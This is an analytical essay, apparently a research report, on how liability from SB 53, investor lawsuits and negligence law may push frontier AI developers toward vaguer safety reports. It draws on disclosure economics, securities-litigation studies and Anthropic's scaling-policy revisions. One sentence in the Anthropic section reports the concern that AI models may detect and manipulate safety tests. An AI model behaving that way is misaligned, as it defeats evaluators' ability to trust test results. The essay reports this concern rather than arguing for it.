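The threat of liability can favour vague wording because a vague claim is harder to prove wrong, and rewriting a sentence costs far less than testing a model again. How strong this incentive is depends mainly on how much the developer could lose. SB 53's penalty is probably too small to change what a large developer writes, but an investor lawsuit could cost enough to do so. Vague wording also carries legal and commercial risks, so it is not always cheaper.

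### The expected cost of a clear claim

The expected cost of a safety claim is the chance that it proves wrong, times the chance that a court then holds the developer liable, times the loss if it does. Suppose a developer thinks its firm conclusion has a 5% chance of proving wrong and that it would then have a 20% chance of being held liable, which makes the overall chance of liability 1%. The expected cost is $10,000 for SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and $10 million for an investor loss of $1 billion.

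The developer will prefer the clear claim if its added benefit exceeds its added expected cost. The benefit might be a sale to a hospital that buys the model because the report states a plain conclusion. The added cost is the clear claim's expected cost minus that of the vague version, which also carries some risk. If the vague version had a quarter of the clear claim's expected cost, the clear claim would add $7,500 under SB 53 and $7.5 million in the investor case. One modest contract would cover the first sum, but few sentences in a safety report could bring in enough business to cover the second.

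If a good-faith defence succeeds four times in five, the expected cost falls to $2,000 for the penalty and $2 million for the investor loss. SB 53 provides such a defence, and the scienter requirement has a similar effect under Rule 10b-5. A company sued under section 11 has no such defence, so its expected cost stays at $10 million.

On these figures, SB 53's penalty alone could hardly change how a company with more than $500 million in revenue words its safety reports. Section 11 liability could, but it applies only to registration statements. The financial threat from consumer law falls between the two. A 1% chance of a $375 million penalty, the amount a New Mexico jury imposed on Meta, has an expected cost of $3.75 million. If liability makes an ordinary system card vaguer, the more likely reason is that the developer fears a consumer or investor lawsuit, including one that uses the card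 as evidence.

The model leaves out legal fees, which a developer usually has to pay even if it wins. If a wrong claim led to a lawsuit half the time and the defence cost $5 million, the expected bill would be $125,000, over twelve times the expected penalty under SB 53. The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the lawyers who approve a report may get the blame for a lawsuit and little credit for a clear conclusion, which would make them more cautious than the figures would justify.

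A developer can also lower the expected cost by gathering more evidence. If a $2 million trial with novices cut the chance of error from 5% to 1%, it would save $8 million in the investor case but only $8,000 under SB 53, so only the larger liability would justify the trial. But the developer could get part of that saving at almost no cost by hedging. Heavy liability therefore encourages both better testing and vaguer wording, and a developer will choose testing only if a clear conclusion has some value to it.

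### What lawyers advise

In June 2026, Pao and colleagues advised companies to check what they tell investors about AI for scope words such as "all", "every", "global" and "fully", which can make a general message testable. They considered plain, nontechnical language safer for public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a statutory or industry definition. They drew on the Cruise ruling, in which investors could sue over "Level 4" but not over "fully driverless". The ruling supports their advice about technical terms better than their advice about scope words, since investors could not sue over a phrase that contained "fully".

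Removing a scope word such as "all" often makes a claim more accurate. If a developer's safeguards stopped 98 of 100 dangerous requests in a test, "our safeguards stop all dangerous requests" is false, and reporting "98 of 100" is both legally safer and more informative. But replacing a technical term with vaguer wording usually loses information. Readers can check "below our High threshold" against the developer's framework, but they have no similar way to check "we consider the cyber risk manageable".

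Some of the lawyers' other advice favours clarity. They tell companies to document the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. A developer can use this documentation to defend a specific statement, and if it cannot document a claim, it learns that it should not make it. The lawyers also recommend using each term consistently across documents, which is hard to do with terms nobody has defined.

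Pao and colleagues want compliance, securities and communications staff to review all statements about AI together. This would catch contradictions, but it would also put each safety conclusion in front of people whose job is to prevent lawsuits. The article is evidence of what lawyers at one firm recommend, but it does not show that any developer has changed a safety report as a result.

### The forms of hedging

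The developer from the invented example could hedge its conclusion about the ten-stage task by writing that the model gives novices no "significant" help, without defining the threshold. A critic would have to establish what "significant" means before proving the sentence false. The developer could also write only that it found "no evidence of" a dangerous ability.

A developer can also list possible harms, such as the model assisting with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. If one of them occurs, the developer can point to the list. But without probabilities, readers cannot tell which dangers the developer takes seriously.

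The developer could also describe a process instead of an outcome, for example by writing "Our safety committee reviewed the results before release." This would be true even if half the committee had objected. The sentence is useful if the report also includes the committee's decision, but on its own it may lead readers to think the committee approved.

Finally, the developer could say nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a paper about models that companies use internally, notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. They can also publish only high-level summaries, for example that staff use a model for "coding assistance". According to the paper, this can protect proprietary methods and reduce reputational damage, though regulators might still find the underlying practices concerning.

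Liability can discourage warnings as well as reassurances. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body that disclosed a risk scenario before anyone had a way to prevent it. If the harm then occurred, the disclosure would show that the organisation had known about the danger. The participants also had a security reason for withholding details, because a detailed scenario could help someone cause the harm. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether a vague passage reflects legal caution, a security concern or real uncertainty.

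### Can a clear promise prove negligence?

A developer might also avoid clear commitments because they could help someone sue it for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A negligence claim does not require a false statement. Suppose the developer promises not to release a model that completes six stages, then releases one that completes seven, and a user causes harm with it. The victims could cite the promise as evidence of what the developer considered reasonable. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", they would have to establish the standard some other way.

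*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes the legal argument for this. American courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, and companies strengthen that evidence when they publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to the standards. One such standard is the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The framework's guidance on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. A developer that had endorsed the framework but had no such plan would struggle to explain why.

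The same legal rule limits what a developer can gain by staying vague. In 1932 a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not equipping the boat with a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without it. A court could likewise find a developer negligent for omitting a reasonable precaution, even if the developer had never promised to take it. People suing over the resulting harm could also subpoena records of what the developer actually did.

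Kierans and colleagues conclude that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's exposure. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence comes from a licensed and inspected industry and concerns records more than public promises. A developer can keep excellent internal records of its testing, which would help it show that it took care, and still publish a commitment too vague to hold it to. The argument from negligence therefore supports careful documentation more than it supports clear public wording.

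### Does SB 53 discourage talk of catastrophe?

Commenters on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the law's false-statement provision would make companies avoid discussing catastrophic risk. One argued that it would, because any statement might turn out to be "materially false or misleading". Another replied that the law exempts honest and reasonable statements, and that the state would probably find it hard to prove a statement was neither. The first answered that saying nothing was probably safer still, especially for a company whose views went against prevailing opinion.

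The second reply was that SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, so they cannot avoid the subject completely. The critic pointed out that nothing requires them to discuss it in podcasts and blog posts. Both are right, so the law limits how silent a developer can be but doesn't remove the incentive to stay silent where speech is optional. An interview may bring the company so little benefit that even a small expected cost outweighs it.

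The provision is likely to deter reassuring claims more than warnings. If someone sincerely warned that AI could kill everyone, the state would struggle to prove that the warning was materially false or misleading. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave such a warning in September 2026, eight months after the law took effect. His example shows that the law has not stopped all public discussion of the risk, though other researchers may have gone quiet.

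### When vague wording is no safer

A vague statement can still be a half-truth if the developer withholds a worse result, such as the run with nine completed stages. The wording would also look deliberate if drafts showed that someone had replaced a clear conclusion with it after the run. Vague wording therefore protects a developer that does not know whether its model is dangerous more than one that knows and hides the danger.

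Readers may also treat vagueness as bad news. Economists call the strongest form of this argument the unravelling result. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number.

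Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport it. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will be vague only if that doesn't lower the buyer's estimate of quality. But a rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if some were too high, others would have to be too low. A salesman whose product was underrated would disclose the data, so no estimate is too low. Therefore none is too high, and the salesman gains nothing by being vague.

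By this argument, a developer whose model completed none of the test's ten stages would announce it. Readers would then infer that a silent developer's model had completed at least one, so a developer whose model completed only one would announce that too, and so on up the scale. Only a developer whose model completed all ten would have nothing to gain by disclosing its result.

### Why silence may survive

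Unravelling depends on strict conditions. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list two: the market knows that the company always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. The first can fail if a developer never ran the ten-stage test. Silence might then mean that a developer has no result, so one with a bad result could stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

Others must also be able to check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A test result is like the diamond's weight, at least for an auditor with access to the logs, while "The model does not pose a catastrophic risk" is closer to the boast. Market pressure should therefore lead developers to disclose test results more readily than safety conclusions.

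The condition that disclosure is free matters most here, because liability makes clear statements costly. Suppose each developer would gain between $0 and $100 million, with every value equally likely, if readers knew the truth about its model's safety. Suppose also that a clear statement adds $10 million in expected liability, and that readers value each silent developer at the average for all silent developers. A developer with a true value of $20 million would earn $10 million by speaking, after subtracting the liability, and the same by staying silent, because $10 million is the average for developers between $0 and $20 million. The fifth of developers with values below $20 million would stay silent. If the expected liability were only $10,000, the cut-off would fall to $20,000 and nearly everyone would speak. An expected cost as small as SB 53's would therefore hardly interfere with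 unravelling, but one as large as in the investor case could stop it for the least safe developers.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes another exception, in which a company does not know what its audience wants to hear. A high cybersecurity score might attract customers who want help finding software flaws but worry regulators who fear attacks. If the developer can't tell which reaction will dominate, its silence doesn't necessarily mean the score was bad.

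Long reports create another problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A system card with hundreds of results could work the same way, but its readers would need to know how many tests the developer had left out.

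Real readers are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people with private information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the people relying on these disclosures were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback.

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested vague disclosure in an experiment with 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and a receiver guessed it. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. One group of senders could disclose any range that contained the true number, and the other could disclose only the exact number or nothing.

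Senders who could be vague typically gave a range from the true number up to 5. Someone with a 2 would say "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver should infer 2 from this, while a naive one would guess the middle, 3.5. Deversi and colleagues classified 57% of receivers as sophisticated and the rest as naive. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could be vague, but only 51.5% of the time when they had to be exact. Even so, naive receivers made smaller mistakes when senders had to be exact. For receivers as a whole, the improvement was statistically significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to senders who followed the strategy the theory predicts.

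Receivers in this experiment learned the true number after every round and improved with practice. Readers of safety reports seldom get such feedback, because they may never find out what the developer behind a vague report knew. But many of them are specialists who know to ask what a report omits, and some regulators can demand the answer.

Liability for hiding bad news can also lead companies to disclose less good news, because investors can take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Marinovic and Varas (2016) show this in *No news is good news*, using a model of companies that face lawsuits for failing to disclose unfavourable information. A developer in that position might omit a reassuring conclusion because readers already assume it. Marinovic and Varas nevertheless find that stricter law can be an efficient way to improve the information investors receive.

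The effect may also depend on how bad the news is. In a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer (2023), when the risk of litigation falls, companies disclose very bad news less often, because they have less to fear from hiding it, but disclose mildly bad news more often. These are models of shareholder lawsuits, and nobody appears to have tested their predictions on AI safety reports.

### Clear opinions with careful grounds

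A developer can also reduce its exposure to liability without being vague by stating a clear opinion and explaining the basis for it, as the invented developer does when it gives its conclusion with its grounds and level of confidence. *Omnicare* and SB 53 both allow such an opinion to be wrong if it is sincere and properly investigated.

Stating reasons gives an opponent more facts to check. If the opinion rests on five factual statements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is wrong. In a registration statement, a material error in one of them could make the developer liable even if the error was innocent. But staff can check such facts before publication by counting the attempts in the logs and asking the two outside experts whether they agree with the summary of their views. These checks would also help to show good faith if the conclusion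 later proved wrong.

A developer that has not tested enough to reach a conclusion can't use this approach. It could either admit this or publish a vague sentence that is still true. The admission would be more useful to readers, but it would also give them a reason to choose a competitor.

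## What happened to wording in other fields where statements carry liability?

Liability can make companies say less if they fear a lawsuit over what they said, or more if they fear one over what they left out. The best evidence comes from US companies' reports to investors, where researchers have compared thousands of documents before and after changes in the law. They disagree about how liability affects the amount companies disclose but agree more about style. Several have found that companies write less readable annual reports when investors can sue more easily.

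### Amount, tone and precision

A company can independently change how much it says, how optimistic it sounds and how precise it is. Suppose it plans to write, "We expect a profit of $2.00 to $2.10 a share," but its lawyers worry about a lawsuit. It could say less by dropping the forecast. It could lower the range to $1.80 to $1.90, which is less optimistic but just as precise. Or it could widen the range to $1.50 to $2.60, which has the same midpoint but is much less useful to investors. It could also keep the forecast and add three pages of warnings that tell investors nothing new about profit.

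Safety reports can change in the same ways. If a developer replaces "about 90% confident" with "fairly confident", its report becomes less precise but not obviously less optimistic, and its length hardly changes.

Researchers usually measure how much a report discloses by counting forecasts or words, and its tone by counting positive and negative words from a fixed list. They measure precision by the width of a forecast range or by how many numbers the text contains. They can use software to apply these measures to thousands of reports, but the measures don't show whether a warning is accurate or a forecast is sincere.

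### Does liability reduce the amount that companies disclose?

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protected companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the law passed, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. This suggests that the fear of lawsuits had kept some companies from issuing forecasts. But the late 1990s were also a boom for technology companies, which gave them more good news to forecast.

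Rosen, reviewing the law two and a half years after its enactment, thought the safe harbour had "wholly failed" to produce more forward-looking disclosure. He argued that it mostly restated protections judges had already developed. Johnson and colleagues offer more direct evidence on disclosure because they counted forecasts.

*Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined companies involved in 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. The companies gave investors less information after being sued, and the study found no sign that their disclosures improved. A published response, *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'* (2009), accepts that the amount and precision of disclosure fell but questions the interpretation. One difficulty is that investors often sue after a company's share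 price has collapsed. A company in that position may stop forecasting because its business has become unpredictable, whether or not it fears another lawsuit.

A lawsuit can change a company's behaviour even if the company wins. In research described by the UCLA Anderson Review, Heflin, Kim, Moon and Pierce (2025) found that companies sued under Rule 10b-5 became more cautious in their financial reporting, although courts dismissed more than half of the cases. The caution also spread to other companies through their auditors' offices. The research concerns accounting rather than wording, but it supports the idea that companies respond to being sued as well as to the damages.

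A 1999 court ruling allowed a better comparison. In a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, required investors to show that a company had been "deliberately reckless". Other circuits required only recklessness. The ruling made lawsuits harder to bring against companies based in the West, but not against companies elsewhere. Researchers could therefore compare how disclosure changed in the two groups, which removes the effect of any trend they shared.

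*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) examined the 1999 Ninth Circuit ruling and two other legal events, and found that companies made fewer earnings forecasts when they expected the risk of lawsuits to fall and more when they expected it to rise. CFO Dive reports that before the ruling, companies in all circuits were equally likely to issue at least one forecast a year. Afterwards, those in the Ninth Circuit were 6% less likely to do so. Three years later they were issuing 2.5 forecasts a year on average, compared with 3.5 elsewhere.

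This is the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues found, probably because investors also sue companies for not disclosing bad news. A company that warns of a bad quarter may avoid a sudden drop in its share price and the resulting lawsuit. If lawsuits become harder to bring, it has less reason to give the warning.

Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, also studied two legal changes, one that lowered litigation risk for Ninth Circuit companies and one that raised it. The quantity and quality of voluntary disclosure fell when the risk fell and rose when it rose. The dot-com crash would not explain why Californian companies made more forecasts when the risk of lawsuits went up, though it might explain why they made fewer after 1999.

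Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, studied a different set of laws and reached the opposite conclusion. These laws govern derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began to require shareholders to ask the board to sue before filing such a suit themselves. Boards usually refuse, because most of their members are often defendants.

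After a state adopted such a law, its companies disclosed more than companies incorporated elsewhere. The researchers' main measure of forecast frequency rose by 12%, which for a typical company meant about 1.1 forecasts a year instead of 0.8. Managers also lengthened their discussion of results in the annual report by 7% and made 8% more voluntary filings. They issued more forecasts of both good and bad news. Most of the increase came from companies that had faced a higher risk of derivative lawsuits, and from industries where sales and profits were hard to predict.

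The laws may not have reduced lawsuits, which weakens this research. Bourveau and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate by Appel that filings had fallen by a third. Toynbee (2021), in *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, reports that she and three colleagues tested this on derivative lawsuits from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant reduction. Such lawsuits were rare in the adopting states before and after the change, and those without a related class action were mostly about matters such as excessive pay or bad mergers. The apparent effects on disclosure and other company behaviour also depended on small choices in the statistical model, and many of the changes had begun before the laws took effect.

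Bourveau and colleagues had checked for such early changes in disclosure and found none. Managers may also have felt safer even if the number of lawsuits did not fall. But Toynbee's evidence makes it doubtful that the extra forecasts were a response to lower liability.

*Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (2023) tries to reconcile the two sets of results. It argues that class actions under Rule 10b-5 are about disclosure, while derivative lawsuits can be about many kinds of wrongdoing, so a change in each affects companies differently. It also finds that more disclosure did not leave investors better informed. After the state laws, companies disclosed more often, but the gap between what better-informed and less-informed investors knew widened. After the court ruling, companies disclosed less often, and the gap did not change significantly.

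The evidence on class actions is mixed. Li (2016) measured the risk of lawsuits by the share of federal judges in a company's circuit who were appointed by Democratic presidents. Where that share was higher, investors filed more class actions and judges dismissed fewer of them. Companies there made fewer voluntary filings, especially ones with important forward-looking information about earnings. Circuits with more Democratic appointees may differ in other ways, such as the industries based there, so this comparison is probably weaker than one based on a sudden ruling. Schantl and Wagenhofer still call the effect of litigation risk on disclosure contentious.

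The results based on the Ninth Circuit are the strongest of these, because the legal change was sudden and the pattern reversed when the risk rose. They suggest that liability can encourage disclosure if companies expect investors to sue over withheld bad news, but they don't show that companies will volunteer reassuring conclusions that might later prove wrong.

### Optimistic wording and lawsuits

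Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman asked whether optimistic language makes a lawsuit more likely in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation* (2011). They used word lists to measure tone and found that investors' lawyers target a company's more optimistic statements, and that companies investors sued had written unusually optimistic earnings announcements. According to The D&O Diary's *use of optimistic language in public disclosure statements* (2012), they concluded that managing tone could be "a straightforward means of reducing litigation risk".

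That advice goes further than the evidence. A company that is hiding a serious problem may both sound optimistic and attract a lawsuit, and gloomier wording would not remove the problem. The research also shows which statements investors sue over, but not whether the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies write.

Wang's (2020) dissertation, *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, studied the effect of the threat of lawsuits, measuring amount, tone and precision separately in the same documents. Wang compared the annual reports of 582 companies in the Ninth Circuit with those of 2,013 companies elsewhere, for the four years before and the four years after the 1999 ruling that made lawsuits harder to bring in that circuit. The table shows how the Ninth Circuit companies' reports changed relative to the others.

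| What Wang measured | How | Change when the risk of lawsuits fell |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Number of words | 2.1% fewer |
| Amount of numerical information | Number of figures in the text | 2.4% more |
| Tone | Optimism that the company's performance and circumstances do not explain | Less optimistic, by about 5% of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles |
| Readability | An index of how hard the text is to read | Easier to read, by about 9% of the same kind of gap |
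| Uncertainty | Share of words that express imprecision, such as "approximate" | No clear change |

Wang concludes that companies replaced words with numbers when they were less afraid of lawsuits, which would mean that liability had kept them from being precise. Securities analysts' forecasts also became more accurate, which is some evidence that the new reports were more useful.

The changes were small. The 2.1% cut was a little over 400 words in an average report of over 20,000, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Wang's count of numerical figures is also a rough measure of precision. It included dates, so a company that listed more dates would seem more precise.

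Companies' tone became less optimistic when the risk of lawsuits fell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if optimism attracts lawsuits. One possible reason is that a company that fears a lawsuit after a drop in its share price may try to soften bad news with positive language. Another is that companies found a more effective way to impress investors. Wang cites research by Hopkins, and by Huang and colleagues, showing that companies in the Ninth Circuit manipulated their reported earnings more after the ruling, so a company can become less honest even as its tone becomes more sober.

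Other evidence links lower liability to greater precision. The ranges in earnings forecasts narrowed after the state laws that Bourveau and colleagues studied, though Toynbee's objections apply to this result too. Companies that investors had sued became less precise, which is consistent with this link. Dong and Zhang, however, found that disclosure quality fell when the risk of lawsuits fell, though quality is a broader concept than precision.

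### Why warnings accumulate

The share of uncertain words may have stayed the same because companies have little reason to delete a warning. Nelson and Pritchard (2014) argue in *Carrot or Stick?* that keeping an existing warning costs a company almost nothing, so the company will leave it in unless it becomes obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the year 2000 computer problem did in 2001. Their earlier paper, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), found that companies added cautionary language when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove it when the risk fell.

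*Carrot or Stick?* followed 181 companies with a high risk of a securities lawsuit and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. For most of that time, companies could choose whether to include risk factors in their annual reports. They had a reason to include them, because the safe harbour for forecasts required meaningful warnings. In December 2005, the SEC made risk factors compulsory for most public companies.

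At the high-risk companies, the median length of the risk factors rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010. At the low-risk companies, the median never passed 600 words while risk factors were voluntary. It jumped after the SEC made them mandatory, but was still typically less than half the high-risk median.

Nelson and Pritchard also measured how much text companies had copied from the year before, because length alone doesn't show whether the warnings were any good. They split each document into overlapping three-word sequences and calculated what share of the distinct sequences in two years' reports appeared in both. Identical documents would score 1, and documents from two different companies scored about 0.02. The typical score from one year to the next was 0.61 for companies at high risk of lawsuits and 0.77 for those at low risk, so both groups reused much of their text, but the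 high-risk companies revised more.

The high-risk companies also wrote more readable and more informative warnings. While disclosing risk factors was voluntary, the amount a company wrote, beyond what its circumstances would predict, was a better guide to the next year's share price fluctuations for high-risk companies than for others. This difference disappeared after the SEC made disclosure mandatory. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that some companies give meaningful warnings only if a regulator requires them.

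The rule did not end copying. Low-risk companies wrote a lot of new text in 2005 to comply, but their reports were soon as similar from one year to the next as they had been before. The comparison between the two groups also has a weakness, because companies that face more lawsuits may simply have more risks to describe, although Nelson and Pritchard controlled for other differences.

Their finding on readability seems to conflict with the research on the Ninth Circuit. Wang found that reports became easier to read when the risk of lawsuits fell, as did Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*. In *Bogging down investors* (2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues found that reports were becoming harder to read everywhere, but more slowly in the Ninth Circuit after the ruling. This was partly because companies there made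 fewer negative statements about the future, especially about risks. These companies seem to have worried less about including enough warnings.

Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. Nelson and Pritchard looked only at risk factors, which courts may disregard if an average investor could not understand them, so companies had a legal reason to write them clearly. The others looked at financial reports more generally, where an extra warning can protect the company while making the document harder to use. All three papers on the Ninth Circuit rely on the same ruling, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had studied three separate legal changes.

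Fu and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the claim that companies never remove warnings. Wang's list of uncertain words may have been too crude to detect the reduction, because a company can delete a paragraph about a possible recession without changing the overall share of words such as "approximate".

Warnings can make a company more willing to discuss the future. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's article *how cautionary language help companies avoid lawsuits and encourage information* (2022) reports that after the SEC's 2005 rule, companies that had not previously disclosed risk factors began to make more forward-looking statements in words rather than figures. It says managers believed the warnings had made such statements less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Disclosure therefore increased, but a statement such as "we expect demand to grow" is much less precise than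 a numerical forecast.

The SEC's rule was also part of a larger reform of how companies sell shares. Bourveau and colleagues cite research by Shroff and others, which found that companies issued a third more forecasts before share offerings once the same reform took effect. Some of the increase that HKUST attributes to the warnings may therefore have had another cause.

In *The effect of securities litigation risk on firm value and disclosure*, Donelson, Hutzler and colleagues (2024) used key events in the Goldman Sachs Supreme Court case to study how litigation risk affects the risk factors that companies disclose. The risk factors became shorter and less like those of other companies in the same industry, which suggests less boilerplate, but their wording also became less firm, with more uncertain and weak terms.

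### What carries over to AI safety reports

The research on earnings forecasts suggests that a developer's response to liability will depend on which lawsuit it expects. A developer that mainly expects regulators or investors to challenge a reassuring conclusion has a reason to leave the conclusion out, while one that expects them to accuse it of hiding a dangerous test result has a reason to publish the result early, as companies do with poor quarterly earnings. The same law can create both incentives, so a report could contain more bad news and fewer reassuring conclusions.

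Developers, like other companies, can easily keep old warnings in new reports. A long list of caveats in a safety report may therefore have built up over several years, and its length is weak evidence of how worried the developer is now. The SEC's 2005 rule is a rough guide to the possible effects of disclosure requirements such as SB 53's. These requirements will probably have the most effect on developers that would otherwise have published little, but they may not stop those developers from copying much of each report from the last one.

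If Bourveau and colleagues' finding about unpredictable industries is correct, it is relevant here, since few industries are harder to predict than frontier AI. A developer that can't tell what users will get its model to do next year has more reason to fear that a confident statement will later look misleading. But given the doubts about the state laws, this effect is plausible but not established.

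Such effects would be much harder to measure in AI because there are so few frontier developers. Wang used 2,595 companies and still found the 2.1% change in length statistically significant in only one of two versions. If a new law applied to six developers instead of 582 companies, and their reports varied as much, the margin of error would be roughly ten times as large. Researchers could reliably detect a change of about 20% but not one of 2%. They would also struggle to find similar developers outside the law's reach for comparison, because frontier developers all sell to the same customers and several publish one report for the whole world.

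Catastrophes are also too rare to provide the feedback that earnings do. A company finds out within about a year whether its profit forecast was right, so Bourveau and colleagues could classify forecasts as optimistic or pessimistic by comparing them with actual earnings. Nobody can similarly check the statement that a model does not pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe could cause far larger losses than those in an ordinary investor lawsuit, so developers may react more strongly to a small chance of liability than the companies in these studies did.

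Profit also has an agreed unit and detailed accounting rules, whereas catastrophic risk has neither. This difference could reverse the pattern Wang found. In an annual report, a wrong number is a common reason for a lawsuit, so a company that fears being sued may prefer words to numbers. In a safety report, the overall judgement of risk is more exposed to liability than a correctly recorded test score. A developer that feared liability might therefore publish more numbers and fewer conclusions. By Wang's measure, its report would look more precise, even though readers would learn less about whether the developer considered the model safe.

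## Have frontier developers' safety documents become more hedged?

Frontier developers' promises about safety have become more conditional since 2023, but their conclusions about risk have not all become vaguer. Anthropic has replaced a commitment to pause with goals it allows itself to miss, yet it now publishes much more detailed conclusions about catastrophic risk than it did in 2023. In the first half of 2025, some developers began replacing firm conclusions about biological weapons with statements that they could not rule out a danger. This was months before SB 53 became law, so that law was probably not the original cause.

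### Anthropic's promises since 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a level. A critic could test that promise by checking whether a model had reached a level and whether the safeguards were in place.

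Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the testing rules. According to Anthropic's changelog, the company replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. It also dropped figures such as a sixfold buffer between the model it tested and the danger threshold, and required full assessments every six months instead of every three.

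When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy, it admitted that it had fallen short of the earlier, more precise rules. Its latest evaluations had finished three days late, and some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic (2026) still lists these lapses on the policy's web page and says that they posed minimal risk. The looser rules made such breaches less likely and harder to prove. But Anthropic also had a good reason to drop the buffer, because it had no way to estimate one with confidence.

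Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May, eight days before it first applied its ASL-3 security standard to a model, it removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the standard had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees were in a position to steal one.

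Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, from February 2026. It now describes the earlier policy as a promise to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. But since version 2.0, a footnote had said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

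Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current in early December, according to Anthropic (2026). It still describes the safety roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic refuses to give guarantees for three of the four dangers the document covers. It gives none for known chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that attackers keep adapting, and none for misaligned models on the grounds that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. On automated research, it says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". It doesn't refuse a guarantee for the fourth danger, novel chemical and biological weapons, but it doesn't say that it expects to meet its industry recommendation either.

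The policy keeps a conditional form of the pause in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors have good safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show what Anthropic knew about its competitors, and Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often not know enough to tell whether the conditions apply.

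The promises that remain firm are mostly about procedure. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports, disclose each redaction in them, and show the unredacted versions to at least 200 employees. It must also pay an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. These commitments are easy to verify, but they don't limit how dangerous a model can be.

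Mowshowitz objected to the rewrite in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions and that the new policy's basic design principle was flexibility. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers preferred honesty about constraints to retaining commitments "that won't be followed in practice", but they feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

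These views are compatible. If Anthropic would not have paused alone, withdrawing the promise made its documents more accurate and also showed that people had been wrong to trust that promise.

### A separate document for the law

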